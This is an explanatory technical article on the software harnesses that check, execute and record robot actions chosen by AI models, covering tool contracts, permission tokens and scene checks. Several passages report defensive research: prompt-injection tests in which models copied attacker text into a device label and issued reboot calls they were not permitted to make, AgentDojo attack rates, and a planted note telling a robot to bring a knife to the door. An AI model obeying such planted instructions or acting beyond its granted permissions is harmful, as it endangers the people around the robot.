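# Physical harnesses for robots run by AI models: how outputs are checked, carried out and recorded

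## What a physical harness is and where it sits in a robot

A physical harness is the software that runs between an AI model and the motors of a robot. The model takes in a person's request and the camera images, and outputs the next step as text, code or a list of numbers. The harness turns that output into calls to the robot's own functions, checks it before and during the motion, uses the sensors to check whether the action worked, and keeps a record. Most of it is conventional software, though some parts may be learned. Robotics researchers began using the name in this sense in 2026, borrowing it from programming assistants, but many of the parts are much older.

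The harness strongly affects how much a robot achieves with a given model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) compares published results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks. The reported success rates range from 22% to 85%. The harness does not explain the whole range, because the evaluations also differed in the task knowledge they supplied and the number of actions they allowed.

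### The cup and the bottle

A person asks a robot to bring the red cup. The robot has a wheeled base, one arm, a two-finger gripper, and cameras on its head and wrist. The cup is on a table across the room with a glass bottle in front of it, so the arm's shortest path to the cup runs through the bottle. The robot could drive to the other side of the table, reach past the bottle, move the bottle, or ask for help.

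A good run ends with the cup in the person's hand, the bottle upright and nobody hurt. If the robot delivers the cup but leaves broken glass behind, it has completed the task and broken a safety condition. The safe success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without breaking any safety condition. A harness that blocked every motion near glass would keep the robot from breaking the bottle, but also from fetching the cup. A harness makes a false veto when it blocks an action that would have been safe.

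### What comes out of the model

A planning model chooses the robot's next step. It is either a language model or a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. It usually outputs a tool call. A tool is a robot capability, such as "navigate to", that the model can call by name with arguments. For example, the call `pick_up(object="red cup")` specifies the action and the object but not how the arm should move.

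The planning model can also write a program, which roboticists call "code as policy". For the cup, the program might locate the bottle, measure the gap between it and the arm's path, shift the bottle 20 centimetres if the gap is too small, and then grasp. Several actions can run before the model is called again. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, value code as an interface because it is executable, inspectable and stateful, so a harness can read the program before running it and use its variables to track the task's progress. They also warn against confusing the code with the physical state it describes. The bottle's position in the program is a camera estimate, and the line that uses it will run without error even if someone has since moved the bottle.

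The remaining kind of output consists of motion commands, with no words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that produces these commands directly from camera images and an instruction. It typically outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of commands such as the gripper positions for the next half-second. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a policy may choose a good motion without exposing the preconditions it relies on or the change it expects. A harness can check the commands against limits on speed and position, but it cannot determine from them that the motion is meant for the cup.

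These outputs often nest. For example, a program calls "pick up", the tool runs a VLA, and the VLA emits chunks. A planning model can also bypass the ready-made skills and use a tool to send the body controller a target pose for the hand, which Grid Robotics calls direct control. Which route works best depends on the model, so a harness that suits one model may hold back its successor. In one experiment that Grid Robotics cites, restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to ready-made skills raised its success rate from 11% to 63%, but it lowered GPT-6 Astra's from 92% to 61%. Astra's rate recovered to 85% when it could choose whether to use, modify or ignore each skill.

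### Layers and rates

Before a command reaches the motors, it passes through layers that run at very different speeds. Grid Robotics calls these layers, from top to bottom, System 2, System 1 and System 0.

| Layer | What it does for the cup | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (System 2) | Chooses to move the bottle first, then grasp the cup | Seconds to tens of seconds per decision for a frontier model |
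| Skills (System 1) | Guides the hand to the cup and closes the gripper | Roughly 5 to 200 updates a second (5–200 Hz) |
| Body control (System 0) | Tracks the commanded motion and keeps the arm and base stable | Roughly 50 to 1,000 updates a second (50 Hz–1 kHz) |

The bottom layer consists of controllers, which are fast local loops that turn targets into motor commands. The rates in the middle row apply to skills that move the robot. Modules in the same layer that detect objects or plan a path run only on request. The top layer's rate also varies, and a smaller model trained for planning can produce a decision roughly once a second.

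In one set of measurements, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per call when it issued actions directly. In that time, a skill running at 50 Hz sends 928 commands, and a 1 kHz controller completes more than 18,000 cycles. Many evaluations hide this delay by pausing the simulator while the model computes. RT-Safe, a simulated city-navigation benchmark, keeps the simulation running, and models with longer response times collided more often in its tests.

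The robot cannot wait for the planning model if the bottle starts to tip or a hand reaches for the same cup, so Grid Robotics puts a real-time event monitor beside the three layers. The monitor tracks the user, the robot's body and the scene, interrupts the planning model when the task may have changed, and can trigger a protective stop under preset rules. Control engineers had safety filters and fallback controllers for this kind of intervention long before language models. A safety filter changes a motion command as little as possible to keep the robot within a defined safe set. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned controller fails a check.

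### From programming assistants to robots

The word has a long history, which Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces from Old French *harneis*, meaning armour and war gear, through the tack of a draught horse to the test harness of software engineering. A test harness runs a piece of code under controlled conditions and observes it. Machine-learning researchers then built evaluation harnesses, which run a finished system on standard tasks and score it. The agent harness differs in its timing, because it acts while the task is under way. Macedo sets four conditions for one:

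- a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface through which the model can perceive and change its environment;
- active management of what enters the model's context, the text and images it works from at each step;
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

The last condition matters most for a robot. An instruction in the prompt to be careful with glass would not meet it.

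Coding agents, which edit and test software on their own, made the term "harness" common. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) date the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026 and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest has about 100 lines, yet its developers report benchmark results in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The larger systems differ from it mainly in safety, recovery, cost control and extensibility. A robot near people needs much of this, even though a coding agent on a test bench can do without it. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes the same layer by its two interfaces. One turns raw signals into observations a model can use, and the other maps the model's output to executable operations.

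Several groups applied the idea to robots within months. Roboticists had already been using the basic loop since 2022, with language models breaking tasks into steps, those steps matched to skills the robot had, and success signals fed back into the plan. The groups borrowed from coding agents the habit of treating everything around the model as a system to design and test in its own right.

Liang and colleagues call this layer the physical harness. In their scheme, a model, the "embodied brain", outputs an intended change in the world or a request for a capability. The harness grounds that output, which means tying a phrase such as "the red cup" to a particular object at particular coordinates. It then finds the tools and controllers for the job, verifies the execution and records what happened. Specialist inference and low-level control are not part of the harness.

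Liang and colleagues also separate a tool from a tool model. In their terms, a tool is the thing the harness finally invokes, such as a gripper, a camera or a mobile base. A tool model is the learned or programmed module that makes the tool useful, such as a grasp planner or a navigation policy. Most builders of robot agents use "tool" more loosely for anything the model can call by name, so "pick up" counts as one tool although it may involve an arm, a gripper and several tool models. The stricter distinction helps when hardware changes. A new gripper may require a new adapter for the grasp planner, but the planning model's request for the red cup can stay the same. They present this as a design hypothesis to test by swapping tools and robot bodies, and don't claim that modular design guarantees it.

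### Where the harness belongs

Researchers roughly agree on which jobs need doing but disagree about which part of the robot should do them. Grid Robotics counts the harness as part of the decision-making system, alongside the model. A planning model's choices depend on the state of the world, the user and the robot's body, which the harness has to assemble from partial, noisy and ageing observations. The group also says that a decision-making system must choose how to proceed and judge how the last step turned out, and that an outsider must be able to identify both kinds of decision. A planner that sequences skills without checking their effects does not qualify.

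Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, argue for the opposite arrangement, which separates permission from planning. The agent proposes an action, a "capability package" defines what the robot can execute, and a separate layer decides what may run now. That layer can allow a request, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person. The title uses "harnessing" as a verb; the paper calls the component a runtime governance layer. They argue that safety rules buried in prompts and agent loops are hard to audit and have to be reworked when the robot moves from a simulator to a room with people in it. Engineers can test a separate layer on its own and change its rules without touching the model. The paper tests the design only in simulation. It includes a proof that no request can bypass the layer, but the proof assumes that the execution system accepts commands only from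 that layer, which is hard to ensure on a real robot.

*Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) proposes a third answer, that the robot's middleware should be the harness. Middleware is the software through which a robot's programs exchange messages, today often ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. A learned model in the control loop changes the trajectory with its output, disrupts the processor's schedule with its varying computing time, and loads the network with its messages, all at once. For example, a model might compute a stable steering command but take too long to do so. The safety filter detects a safe trajectory, the scheduler detects a late task, and the network detects a large message, but no component detects that the delay has made the command unsafe. Middleware has some information about the trajectory, the schedule and the network.

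Lee and colleagues also object that a check on each named capability misses end-to-end models, which emit continuous motion without naming any capability. They propose putting the check at the publishing step, since every command leaves the application through it. The three enforcement mechanisms their proposal calls for do not yet exist in ROS 2 as general features.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different outputs in mind. Qin and colleagues check requests for capabilities. Lee and colleagues focus on models inside the real-time loop, and explicitly exclude planners that run offline or whose plans a person vets. The cup robot needs both kinds of check. It needs permission once for each call to pick up the cup, and a check on every motion command to keep its elbow off the bottle.

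The disagreement about independence is more serious. If the planning model and its checks form one system, a single fault could disable them together. Grid Robotics addresses this by putting hard limits on force and speed below the harness, along with a protective stop that works even when the model or the harness fails. This again separates the most critical safeguards from the decision-making system, which seems right wherever the other safeguards are placed. The broad definition of a physical harness is the runtime layer outside the model that grounds its outputs, calls tools and controllers, checks execution and records it. This definition is compatible with all three placements.

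### What software supplies and the physical world does not

A coding agent works in an environment built for machines to read. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Thea, a robot harness modelled on those for coding agents. Their paper, *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, identifies two advantages that a coding agent gets from its environment. It can read the state of its world, because files are text and stay the same until something changes them. It can also tell whether an action worked, because a program that finishes returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. A robot gets a stream of partial images instead, and a VLA has no built-in signal that it is done. After the gripper closes, it may be holding the cup, the cup may have slipped, or the fingers may have missed it.

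The missing exit code matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose that fetching the cup takes five steps and that each succeeds 85% of the time, independently of the others. If the robot never checks its work, it completes the whole task in 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of runs. Retrying failed steps would raise that figure considerably, but only if the harness can detect which steps failed.

Coding agents also have a sandbox, an isolated environment that their developers can copy and reset, and they can undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version. A robot has no general way to restore a broken bottle. Simulators can partly substitute for a sandbox, but they reproduce the motion of rigid bodies better than many kinds of contact. A program also usually waits while a model computes, whereas a rolling bottle keeps moving.

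The robot's body also changes. Motors heat up over hours of work and battery voltage drops, so the same command can produce a weaker or later motion. Grid Robotics cites a simulation study that varied only hardware and set-up factors, such as camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the highest severity of these changes, the pooled success rate of eight VLAs fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

Digital work is less convenient for agents that operate ordinary computer screens, because they have to work from pixels. The tasks they can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter, measured by how long a human would take, than those agents can complete in software and reasoning. This comparison does not isolate the cause, but it fits the view that coding agents succeed partly because of the environment they work in.

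### The life of one call

Physical actions have no exit codes or undo, so the harness has to determine the status of each action itself. Grid Robotics sets out a minimal sequence for every physical call. Suppose the robot has already moved the bottle aside and the planning model's next call is to get the cup.

1. Propose. The planning model requests `pick_up(object="red cup")`. Nothing moves yet.
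2. Admit. The harness compares the request with the current scene and with the tool's capability contract, which declares its inputs, units, reference frames, preconditions, expected effects, limits and failure modes. A minute earlier, with the bottle still in the way, the harness should have rejected the same request here.
3. Dispatch. The harness sends the call to the skill and labels the attempt, so that it can match a late reply to the right one.
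4. Execute. The skill guides the arm at its own rate, the controllers keep the body stable, and the event monitor keeps watching.
5. Confirm the end. The harness establishes that the motion has stopped, and whether the skill completed, failed or stopped on a cancellation. Even "completed" says nothing yet about the cup.
6. Verify the effect. An outcome evaluator, a component separate from the acting model, compares sensor evidence with the post-condition, a statement of what the world should look like if the call succeeded. Here the cup should be between the fingers and clear of the table. Thea runs such an evaluator after every manipulation.
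7. Commit progress. Only now does the harness record that the robot holds the cup, so that the next step can build on it.

The harness needs to handle rejection, failure, cancellation and unknown outcomes separately. If the skill's reply never arrives, the arm may still have moved. Sending the command again could make the robot perform the action twice, so the harness should first query the status of the original call and check the scene.

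The harness also has to wait when it cancels a motion. Suppose the person says, halfway through the grasp, that they meant the blue cup. The harness can request a cancellation and the skill can accept it while the arm is still moving, so the harness has to confirm that the arm has stopped in a position it can hold before sending the next motion.

A verified physical effect may still not be what the user wanted. If there were two red cups on the table, the robot may be securely holding the wrong one. Grid Robotics therefore assesses the physical effect separately from the user's intent and judges the whole task by the intent. Committed facts can also become outdated. If the robot is bumped while crossing the room, "the robot is holding the cup" needs fresh evidence, though "the robot grasped the cup" remains true. The trace of a run is the time-ordered record of its observations, requests,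 checks, commands and outcomes. Liang and colleagues propose a standard form for it, the Trace Card.

The sequence fits a single tool call best. A program may contain a dozen calls, and the harness must admit each one separately because earlier calls change the scene in which later ones run. An action chunk may finish in a fraction of a second, before a planning model could respond to it. The harness can admit and verify the "pick up" call as a whole, but the chunks inside it need checks fast enough to keep up with the motion.

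## Defining the calls a model may make

Before a harness can admit or reject a call, an engineer has to write down in the capability contract what the call means and when the robot may carry it out.

### A contract for picking up the red cup

The contract below is for the cup robot's "pick up" tool. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would measure them on its own arm.

```yaml
tool: pick_up
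version: 1.2.0
purpose: Grasp one free-standing object and lift it off its surface

inputs:
  object:       {type: object_ref}      # e.g. cup_2, from the current scene
  grip_force:   {type: float, unit: N, range: [2, 15], default: 6}
  lift_height:  {type: float, unit: m, range: [0.05, 0.30], default: 0.10}
frame: robot_base                       # x forward, y left, z up

preconditions:
  - the gripper is empty and the base is stationary
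  - the cameras located the object less than 2 s ago, to within 0.01 m
  - the object is 0.30 to 0.75 m from the shoulder joint
  - the planned path stays 0.05 m away from every other object
resources:  [arm, gripper, wrist_camera]   # no other tool may use these
permission: tableware.move
time_limit: 20 s                        # then stop, hold position, report

expected_effect: holding(object)
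post_condition: >                       # for the outcome evaluator only
  The named object is between the fingers, clear of the surface,
  and stays there for 1 s. Every other object is upright where it was.

refusal_reasons: [invalid_argument, unknown_object, not_permitted,
                  out_of_reach, path_blocked]
failure_reasons: [missed_grasp, dropped_object, timed_out, cancelled, unknown]
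```

With this contract, the model's call can be as short as `pick_up(object="cup_2")`. Here `cup_2` is a reference that the harness assigns to one object in its model of the scene. The harness can look up a reference and reject one that does not exist, but it cannot do this with the phrase "the red cup" until that phrase has been matched to a particular cup. In the Thea harness, the planning model does the matching. If the scene lists three cups, it can fetch the stored picture of each and check the colour. Thea's "pick up" tool also accepts a plain description. In one logged run, the robot grasped an orange juice by name because the harness had no reliable reference for it. Plain descriptions keep the robot working when its scene model has gaps, but the harness cannot check them by looking them up.

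Every number needs a unit, and every position needs a frame, meaning the origin and axes it is measured from. Half a metre ahead of the robot's base is a different place from half a metre ahead of its wrist camera. *RegenHarness* (2026), a robot harness with typed contracts, therefore requires a navigation target to include a coordinate frame, a position and a tolerance. Frame errors are common. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated checker that found 190 frame errors across 180 public ROS projects.

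The contract lists refusals and failures separately because a refused call does not move the robot, so the model can correct the call and send it again. After a failure, the harness has to inspect the scene before the model tries again. *DynaHarness* (2026) also records refusals so that engineers can tell an unresolved command from a failed action. To test the last precondition, on the path, the harness checks the geometry of the planned motion after running the simpler tests.

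Many robot interfaces specify only the types of their inputs and outputs. Qin and colleagues tested whether it is worth adding fields such as those for resources, permission and version. They reconstructed contracts from the published interfaces of robot software modules, then ran a checker on integration bugs that other people had documented. The checker predicted 10 of 32 bugs (31%) in one collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in another. The best comparison methods, which check message types and communication settings, predicted at most 19% in either collection. The checker also raised no false alarms on compatible modules.

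The clearest gain was in catching resource conflicts, where two modules claim the same hardware, because every comparison method missed them. Checking for changes between versions also helped. There is no such evidence yet for the permission and recovery fields, because the team found no documented bugs to test them on. More than two-thirds of the bugs in the first collection would have passed even the full check, so a complete contract catches only some bugs.

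### What the body allows

A reach of 0.30 to 0.75 metres applies only to one arm on one robot. *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for robots that both drive and grasp, therefore defines a separate library of skills for each robot body. Each skill has a kinematic requirement, a condition on the robot's geometry that must be met before the robot attempts the skill.

Thea collects the facts about a body in a short document called the embodiment profile, which stays in the planning model's context throughout a session. It has three parts:

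- The operational envelope gives the base's footprint, the ways it can move, and the arm's reach and working height.
- The perception configuration lists the kinds of sensor data available and the camera views the model can request.
- The base-relative positions give the location of each camera, and of each gripper in its starting posture.

In the cup example, the model can use the footprint to judge whether the robot fits between the table and the wall, and the reach to judge how close the robot must park. Wang and colleagues ran Thea on three different robots. They wrote a new profile and new tool implementations for each but kept the main loop. Liang and colleagues propose a fuller record, the Embodiment Card, which adds calibration, control rates, safety limits and the assumptions built into the controllers. These additions are probably more useful to the harness than to a language model.

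A profile tells the model the robot's limits but does not enforce them. The model can read that the arm reaches 0.75 metres and still call "pick up" on a cup 0.90 metres away, so the contract needs the same limit as a precondition. Engineers would do well to generate the profile and the contract from one file. Otherwise, when they fit a new gripper, they may update the limit in one and not the other.

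### How Thea packages a tool

Thea defines its tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to software. The schema, the part of each tool's contract that the model reads, has three fields: a name, a description and a list of typed inputs. Thea generates all three from an ordinary Python function.

The description has to cover more than it would for a coding tool, because a learned grasping policy sometimes fails. It gives the preconditions, how the policy tends to behave, and what to try after a failure. Thea also appends lessons from past runs, such as moving forward before retrying "open drawer" if no gap has appeared.

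Every call returns a result in the same format, with either a success flag and a value or a failure flag and a reason, such as the robot being too far from the target to grasp it. A failed call never raises a software exception, so the model can read the reason and choose another step. When a tool runs a learned policy, a "success" may contain only an identifier for the run. It means the policy has started, and evidence of the physical result comes later.

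The harness runs hooks, pieces of fixed code that the model cannot skip, between the model and the tool. A hook that runs before the tool can block the call or rewrite it. Thea's main pre-call hook takes a fresh reading of the distance to nearby obstacles before the base moves. If the model requests a forward move of 0.80 metres, the most the schema allows, and only 0.50 metres is safe, the hook shortens the move. Another hook calls the outcome evaluator after every manipulation, so the model cannot leave out the check.

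The post-condition is in the same file as the tool, but only the evaluator receives it, so rewriting the prompt doesn't change the criterion for success. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for checking device actions, gives its planner both the expected effects of each call and the evidence that the task requires. A planner needs to know the effects because "place" makes sense only after a call that leaves something in the gripper. The cup contract gives `expected_effect` to the model and `post_condition` to the evaluator.

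Wang and colleagues also specify where each instruction belongs. Instructions about one tool go into that tool's description. On the cup robot, "grasp mugs by the body, not the handle" would go into the description of "pick up". Rules that must never be left to the model to follow, such as "never drive with the arm extended", go into hooks. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context, stays short and names no particular tool. It would include "make one tool call at a time".

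House rules, such as what to leave alone when tidying a desk, go into separate text files that the model loads when it needs them. Thea calls these files skills, although they contain only advice. It never puts a manipulation policy in a skill file, because hooks and evaluation apply only to tool calls. The published experiments compare whole systems, so they do not show how much the hooks or the hidden post-conditions contribute on their own.

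### How much freedom to give the model

Thea's tools are a narrow interface, since the model picks from a fixed list and fills in a few values. An engineer can also let the model write programs or set motion targets for the hand. The more freedom the model has, the less the harness can check before the robot moves.

| Interface | What the model outputs | What the harness can check first | Flexibility |
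|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded skills | `pick_up(object="cup_2")` | Tool, object, values, permission and preconditions | Only actions that someone has packaged as tools |
| Free code | A program that calls perception and motion functions | Which functions the program uses, then each call as it comes up | New combinations of existing functions |
| Direct motion targets | A position or displacement for the hand | Reach, speed and collisions, but not the purpose | Any motion the arm can make |

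*CaP-X* (2026), a test environment for coding agents on robots, shows how free code works. The model writes a Python program, and the environment runs it to the end before the model gets another turn. The program calls perception functions that return objects instead of raw pixels, and motion planners that work out the joint angles. Each function can have its own contract, but the harness cannot list all the calls in advance, because a loop that nudges the bottle until the gap is wide enough might run twice or fifty times. The contract for a program should therefore also limit its total time and number of calls.

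Narrow interfaces used to be better for performance as well as for checking. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language models with several ways of controlling robots. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, even though the simulator paused while they computed. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA), but on tasks the VLA could already do, the pair did worse than the VLA alone.

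Those results date from July 2026, and some of them no longer hold for newer models. In the comparison cited earlier, GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it was limited to ready-made skills. These skills are the easiest interface to check, but they now greatly reduce the performance of a model that strong. One reasonable compromise is to offer the bounded tools by default and apply stricter motion checks whenever the model bypasses them.

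### What schema validation catches and misses

Schema validation checks the form of a call against the contract before anything moves. It catches unknown tools, missing values, values of the wrong type and numbers outside their range. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) apply it to electron microscopes. They write that language models often send well-formed but unreasonable requests, such as a stage tilt of 95° or a negative exposure time. Their server rejects any tilt beyond 80° in either direction and returns an error that identifies the faulty field, so the model can try a value within range. Each instrument also declares its capabilities, and a call for a capability it lacks returns "unsupported".

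They call this "bounded execution" and avoid the word "safety" because a schema does not replace hardware interlocks or an operator's approval. They have tested it only on a simulated microscope. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals its view of how AI agents should interact* reports that Anthropic has shared a preview of MHS, a common interface of this kind, with manufacturers and research groups.

A schema cannot catch a valid call on the wrong object. `pick_up(object="bottle_1")` has the right type and could meet every precondition even if the person asked for the cup. A schema also doesn't show who is entitled to make a call, so a visitor's request to open the medicine drawer has the same form as the owner's.

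*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) measured how much this second gap matters. The Device Context Protocol (DCP) is for small devices such as lamps and door locks. Each device has a manifest that lists its calls, with the types, units, ranges and required permission for each. A program called the Bridge checks every call before it sends anything to the device.

Yang gave five language models three tools for a smart lamp: set the brightness, set a text label, and reboot. The models received 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and produced 675 tool calls. Yang then ran every call through the checks of four protocols. The calls included 138 requests to reboot the lamp, which the models had no permission to do. DCP rejected all 138, as did OpenAPI, a standard for web services, when Yang set it up with permission scopes. MCP and IoT-MCP, a version of MCP for small devices, passed all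 138 because the calls were well formed and those schemas have no field for the caller's permissions.

This result follows from the design, since a call that needs a missing permission cannot pass, even if the attack goes unrecognised. Yang used only adversarial prompts, so the test does not measure false vetoes. It also left out the leading closed models. When a prompt told the models to set the brightness to 200, they usually sent 100 instead, so range checks had few calls to reject. DCP rejected only 11% of the calls in that category.

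Some prompts in the test contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads. In 153 of the 160 resulting calls, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. DCP, Yang's own design, at first accepted every such label because its text fields had no limit on length or permitted characters. Yang added both limits in 12 lines of code. DCP then rejected 118 of the 153 labels and the other seven calls, which were reboots. In total, it rejected 78% of the 160 calls, compared with 1% for the MCP protocols.

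The remaining 35 labels still passed. Odd text on a lamp does little harm, but robot tools also have text fields. FEIJOA's "pick" skill, for example, accepts an optional plain-language instruction. If such text goes to a VLA, it can change how the arm moves, so it should be limited as strictly as grip force.

### Capability tokens

DCP grants permissions through a capability token, a signed list of permissions with an expiry time. Its tokens are coarse. One that includes `lamp.write` covers every call under that permission, as often as the model likes, until it expires. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use much narrower tokens, each tied to one action, one resource and a set number of uses. They built the system for software agents, but the same steps would work for the cup:

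1. Set the policy. The person responsible for the robot specifies in advance that `pick_up` may act on tableware for the purpose of fetching, and that each token lasts 30 seconds and covers one use.
2. Request. The planning model proposes `pick_up` on `cup_2` and declares its purpose.
3. Decide. A policy engine outside the model checks that the tool exists, that the policy allows this purpose, and that the agent has the permissions this call depends on. It also refuses if the new token would complete a forbidden combination, or if the agent has lost its good standing after earlier violations.
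4. Sign. The engine writes the agent, session, action, object, purpose, expiry time and number of uses into a token, then signs it with a private key. Any later change to the token makes the signature invalid.
5. Verify. A separate gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. It also checks that the token is still valid, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the call matches it. If the call now names `bottle_1`, the gateway rejects it.
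6. Delegate. One agent may pass the job to another, but the new token must keep the same action and object. It cannot last longer or allow more uses, and it must allow fewer further handovers.

The model declares its own purpose, so the declaration proves nothing about what the model is doing. It only stops the model from using a token issued for one purpose to do something else.

The policy engine also checks where sensitive values came from. In a banking example, it rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears in a document the agent has read but not in the user's request. For a robot, the untrusted document could be a note on the table that reads "bring the knife to the door". The engine would refuse a call whose target came only from the note.

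Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with 949 attacks. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 46% of the time without the system and 5% with it. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33% to zero. The system also refused some legitimate work, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-5.4. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted only the text of its answer or used values and data fields that the policy had left unprotected. Issuing and verifying a token each took less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a planning model's response time.

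None of these tests involved a robot, and physical motion complicates the expiry time. If a grasp starts in the token's last second, stopping it at expiry could make the robot drop the cup. The token should therefore govern only when an action may start, and separate rules should govern when it stops. The guarantee also depends on every motor command passing through the gateway.

### A typed contract on a pouring robot

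In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) tested a typed contract on a real arm in August 2026. The arm had to pick up a container, pour its contents into another, and put the first container back. The planning model, Claude Sonnet 4, received a text description of the objects the cameras had detected. The model could name objects and set a few values, but not specify positions or paths for the arm.

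The "pour" tool takes a target container, a tilt angle and a duration. For each call, a server checks first that the required fields are present and have the right types, then that the numbers are within their limits, and finally that the target is an object in the current scene. A call that passes goes to a fixed motion template, and the arm moves only after a geometric check of the whole path.

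When a request is unclear, the system restricts which tools the model can call. If someone says "pour the coffee into the cup" and there are two cups, the model may query the cameras or ask the person, but it cannot call the tools that move the arm. If the request remains unclear, the task stops. This prevents some errors that schema validation misses, because the model cannot act on a guess about which cup the person meant. It works only when the system recognises that the request is ambiguous.

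The team ran four tasks of increasing difficulty, ten times each, and compared the full system with four alternatives. One was a hand-written script that used the same motions. The other three were the full system with one part removed: the fixed order of steps, the return to a safe pose between stages, or the ability to retry.

| Task | Full system | Script | No fixed order | No safe pose | No retry |
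|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 72.5% | 50% | 47.5% | 40% | 25% |

Over all 40 trials, the full system succeeded 29 times and the script 20 times. The script led by only one trial on the easiest task. Its success rate fell sharply in the cluttered scene, which is more informative, because a fixed script could not adapt to distracting objects and tight spaces. Retrying made the largest difference. Many failures were temporary, such as when the arm could not reach a grasp position, and planning again often found another.

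The experiment supports the design as a whole, but it does not measure what the typed contract adds, because every version with a language model kept schema validation. A trial counted as a success if the contents reached the right container and the source container went back to its place. This measures the task success rate, which may differ from the safe success rate.

Hong and colleagues then gave the system a new task, putting fruit into a bowl. They had to add only a tool schema and a motion template, and the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the cameras gave the wrong position for an object near the edge of their view, and the arm hit something as it reached for the fruit. The call itself met the contract, because the error was in the harness's data about the scene.

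## Checking a proposed action before the robot moves

A call can satisfy its capability contract and still be wrong for the robot's actual surroundings, as when the pouring robot reached for fruit that was not where the cameras had located it. The harness therefore compares each call with the scene before the robot moves. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* calls this the "admit" step in its sequence.

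The checks range from a quick lookup to a physics simulation that takes minutes to prepare, and a harness saves time by running the fastest first. This order also produces more specific error messages. If the cup is missing, a lookup can report that, whereas a path planner can report only that it found no path.

| Check | What the harness establishes for the cup | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene record | `cup_2` exists and a camera saw it recently | A lookup and a clock |
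| Preconditions | The gripper is empty and the base is stationary | Current sensor readings |
| Reach | The hand can get to the cup at a usable angle | The arm's geometry |
| Path | The whole motion stays clear of the bottle | 3D shapes of everything nearby |
| Written rules | The plan moves the bottle before grasping the cup | The full plan and the rules as formulas |
| Simulation | The cup rises with the gripper and the bottle stays upright | A physical model of the scene |

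The rule check is quick once the formulas exist, but it comes late because writing the formulas for a new scene can require a call to a language model.

### The scene record and its age

Thea keeps its scene record as a graph, with an entry for each object and relations such as "on", "inside" and "near" between them. The entry that Wang and colleagues print for one cup contains the coordinates of the cup's centre, the size of a box around it (about 10 by 13 by 10 centimetres), a confidence of 1.0, the time a camera last saw it and a stored picture. A lookup may miss a cup that is behind a bottle or in a cupboard, so Thea's model looks again or inspects a likely container before treating the cup as absent.

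*GAVEL* (2026), a planner for long household tasks, distinguishes the physical state of the world, written G\*, from the robot's estimate of it, a graph written G. The planner can check a plan only against G, but the arm moves in G\*, so errors in G can make the check wrong. GAVEL updates G as the robot travels. For example, if the robot enters a room and does not see a particular cup, the planner removes that room from the cup's possible locations.

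The age of a position measurement matters because the object may have moved since. The contract for "pick up" allows a position up to two seconds old. A bottle rolling at 10 centimetres a second covers 20 centimetres in that time, four times the clearance the contract requires. The two-second limit is therefore reasonable only when nothing on the table is moving.

The planning model takes time to respond, more than 18 seconds per call for GPT-6 Astra, so a position that was current when the model read it is out of date when the call arrives. The harness therefore has to check again at that point. Thea's pre-call hook does this for the wheeled base. It can shorten a drive, or block a navigation call if no direction is clear.

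The robot's own actions also make the record out of date. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves an object, then interprets its next instruction using the original 3D reconstruction and searches beneath the table for the object it has just moved. Rebuilding the record from new images only partly solves this, because the object may now be hidden or the system may give it a new identifier. In the second case, `cup_2` in the old plan no longer refers to anything.

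A harness can instead update the record from the action itself. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) does this as soon as an action ends. After `pick(cup, table)`, it deletes from its graph the fact that the cup is on the table and adds the fact that the robot is holding it. It then checks the effect and corrects the graph if the grasp failed. Thea changes its record only after its outcome evaluator confirms the grasp, which seems safer.

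### Preconditions, reach and path

Joint and wheel sensors can confirm that the gripper is empty and the base is stationary, but checking preconditions about the scene requires a camera. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* describes a system that checks these preconditions before each action and moves the robot to get a better view when the evidence is unclear. If the camera images don't match its graph of the scene, the system corrects the graph and makes a new plan.

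A distance limit, such as the contract's 0.30 to 0.75 metres, is only a first test of reach, because the cup may be 0.60 metres away and still require a wrist angle that the arm cannot achieve. On the pouring robot, Hong and colleagues generate possible grasps around the object and use inverse kinematics to compute the joint angles that would put the hand in each pose. They discard every grasp for which no such angles exist.

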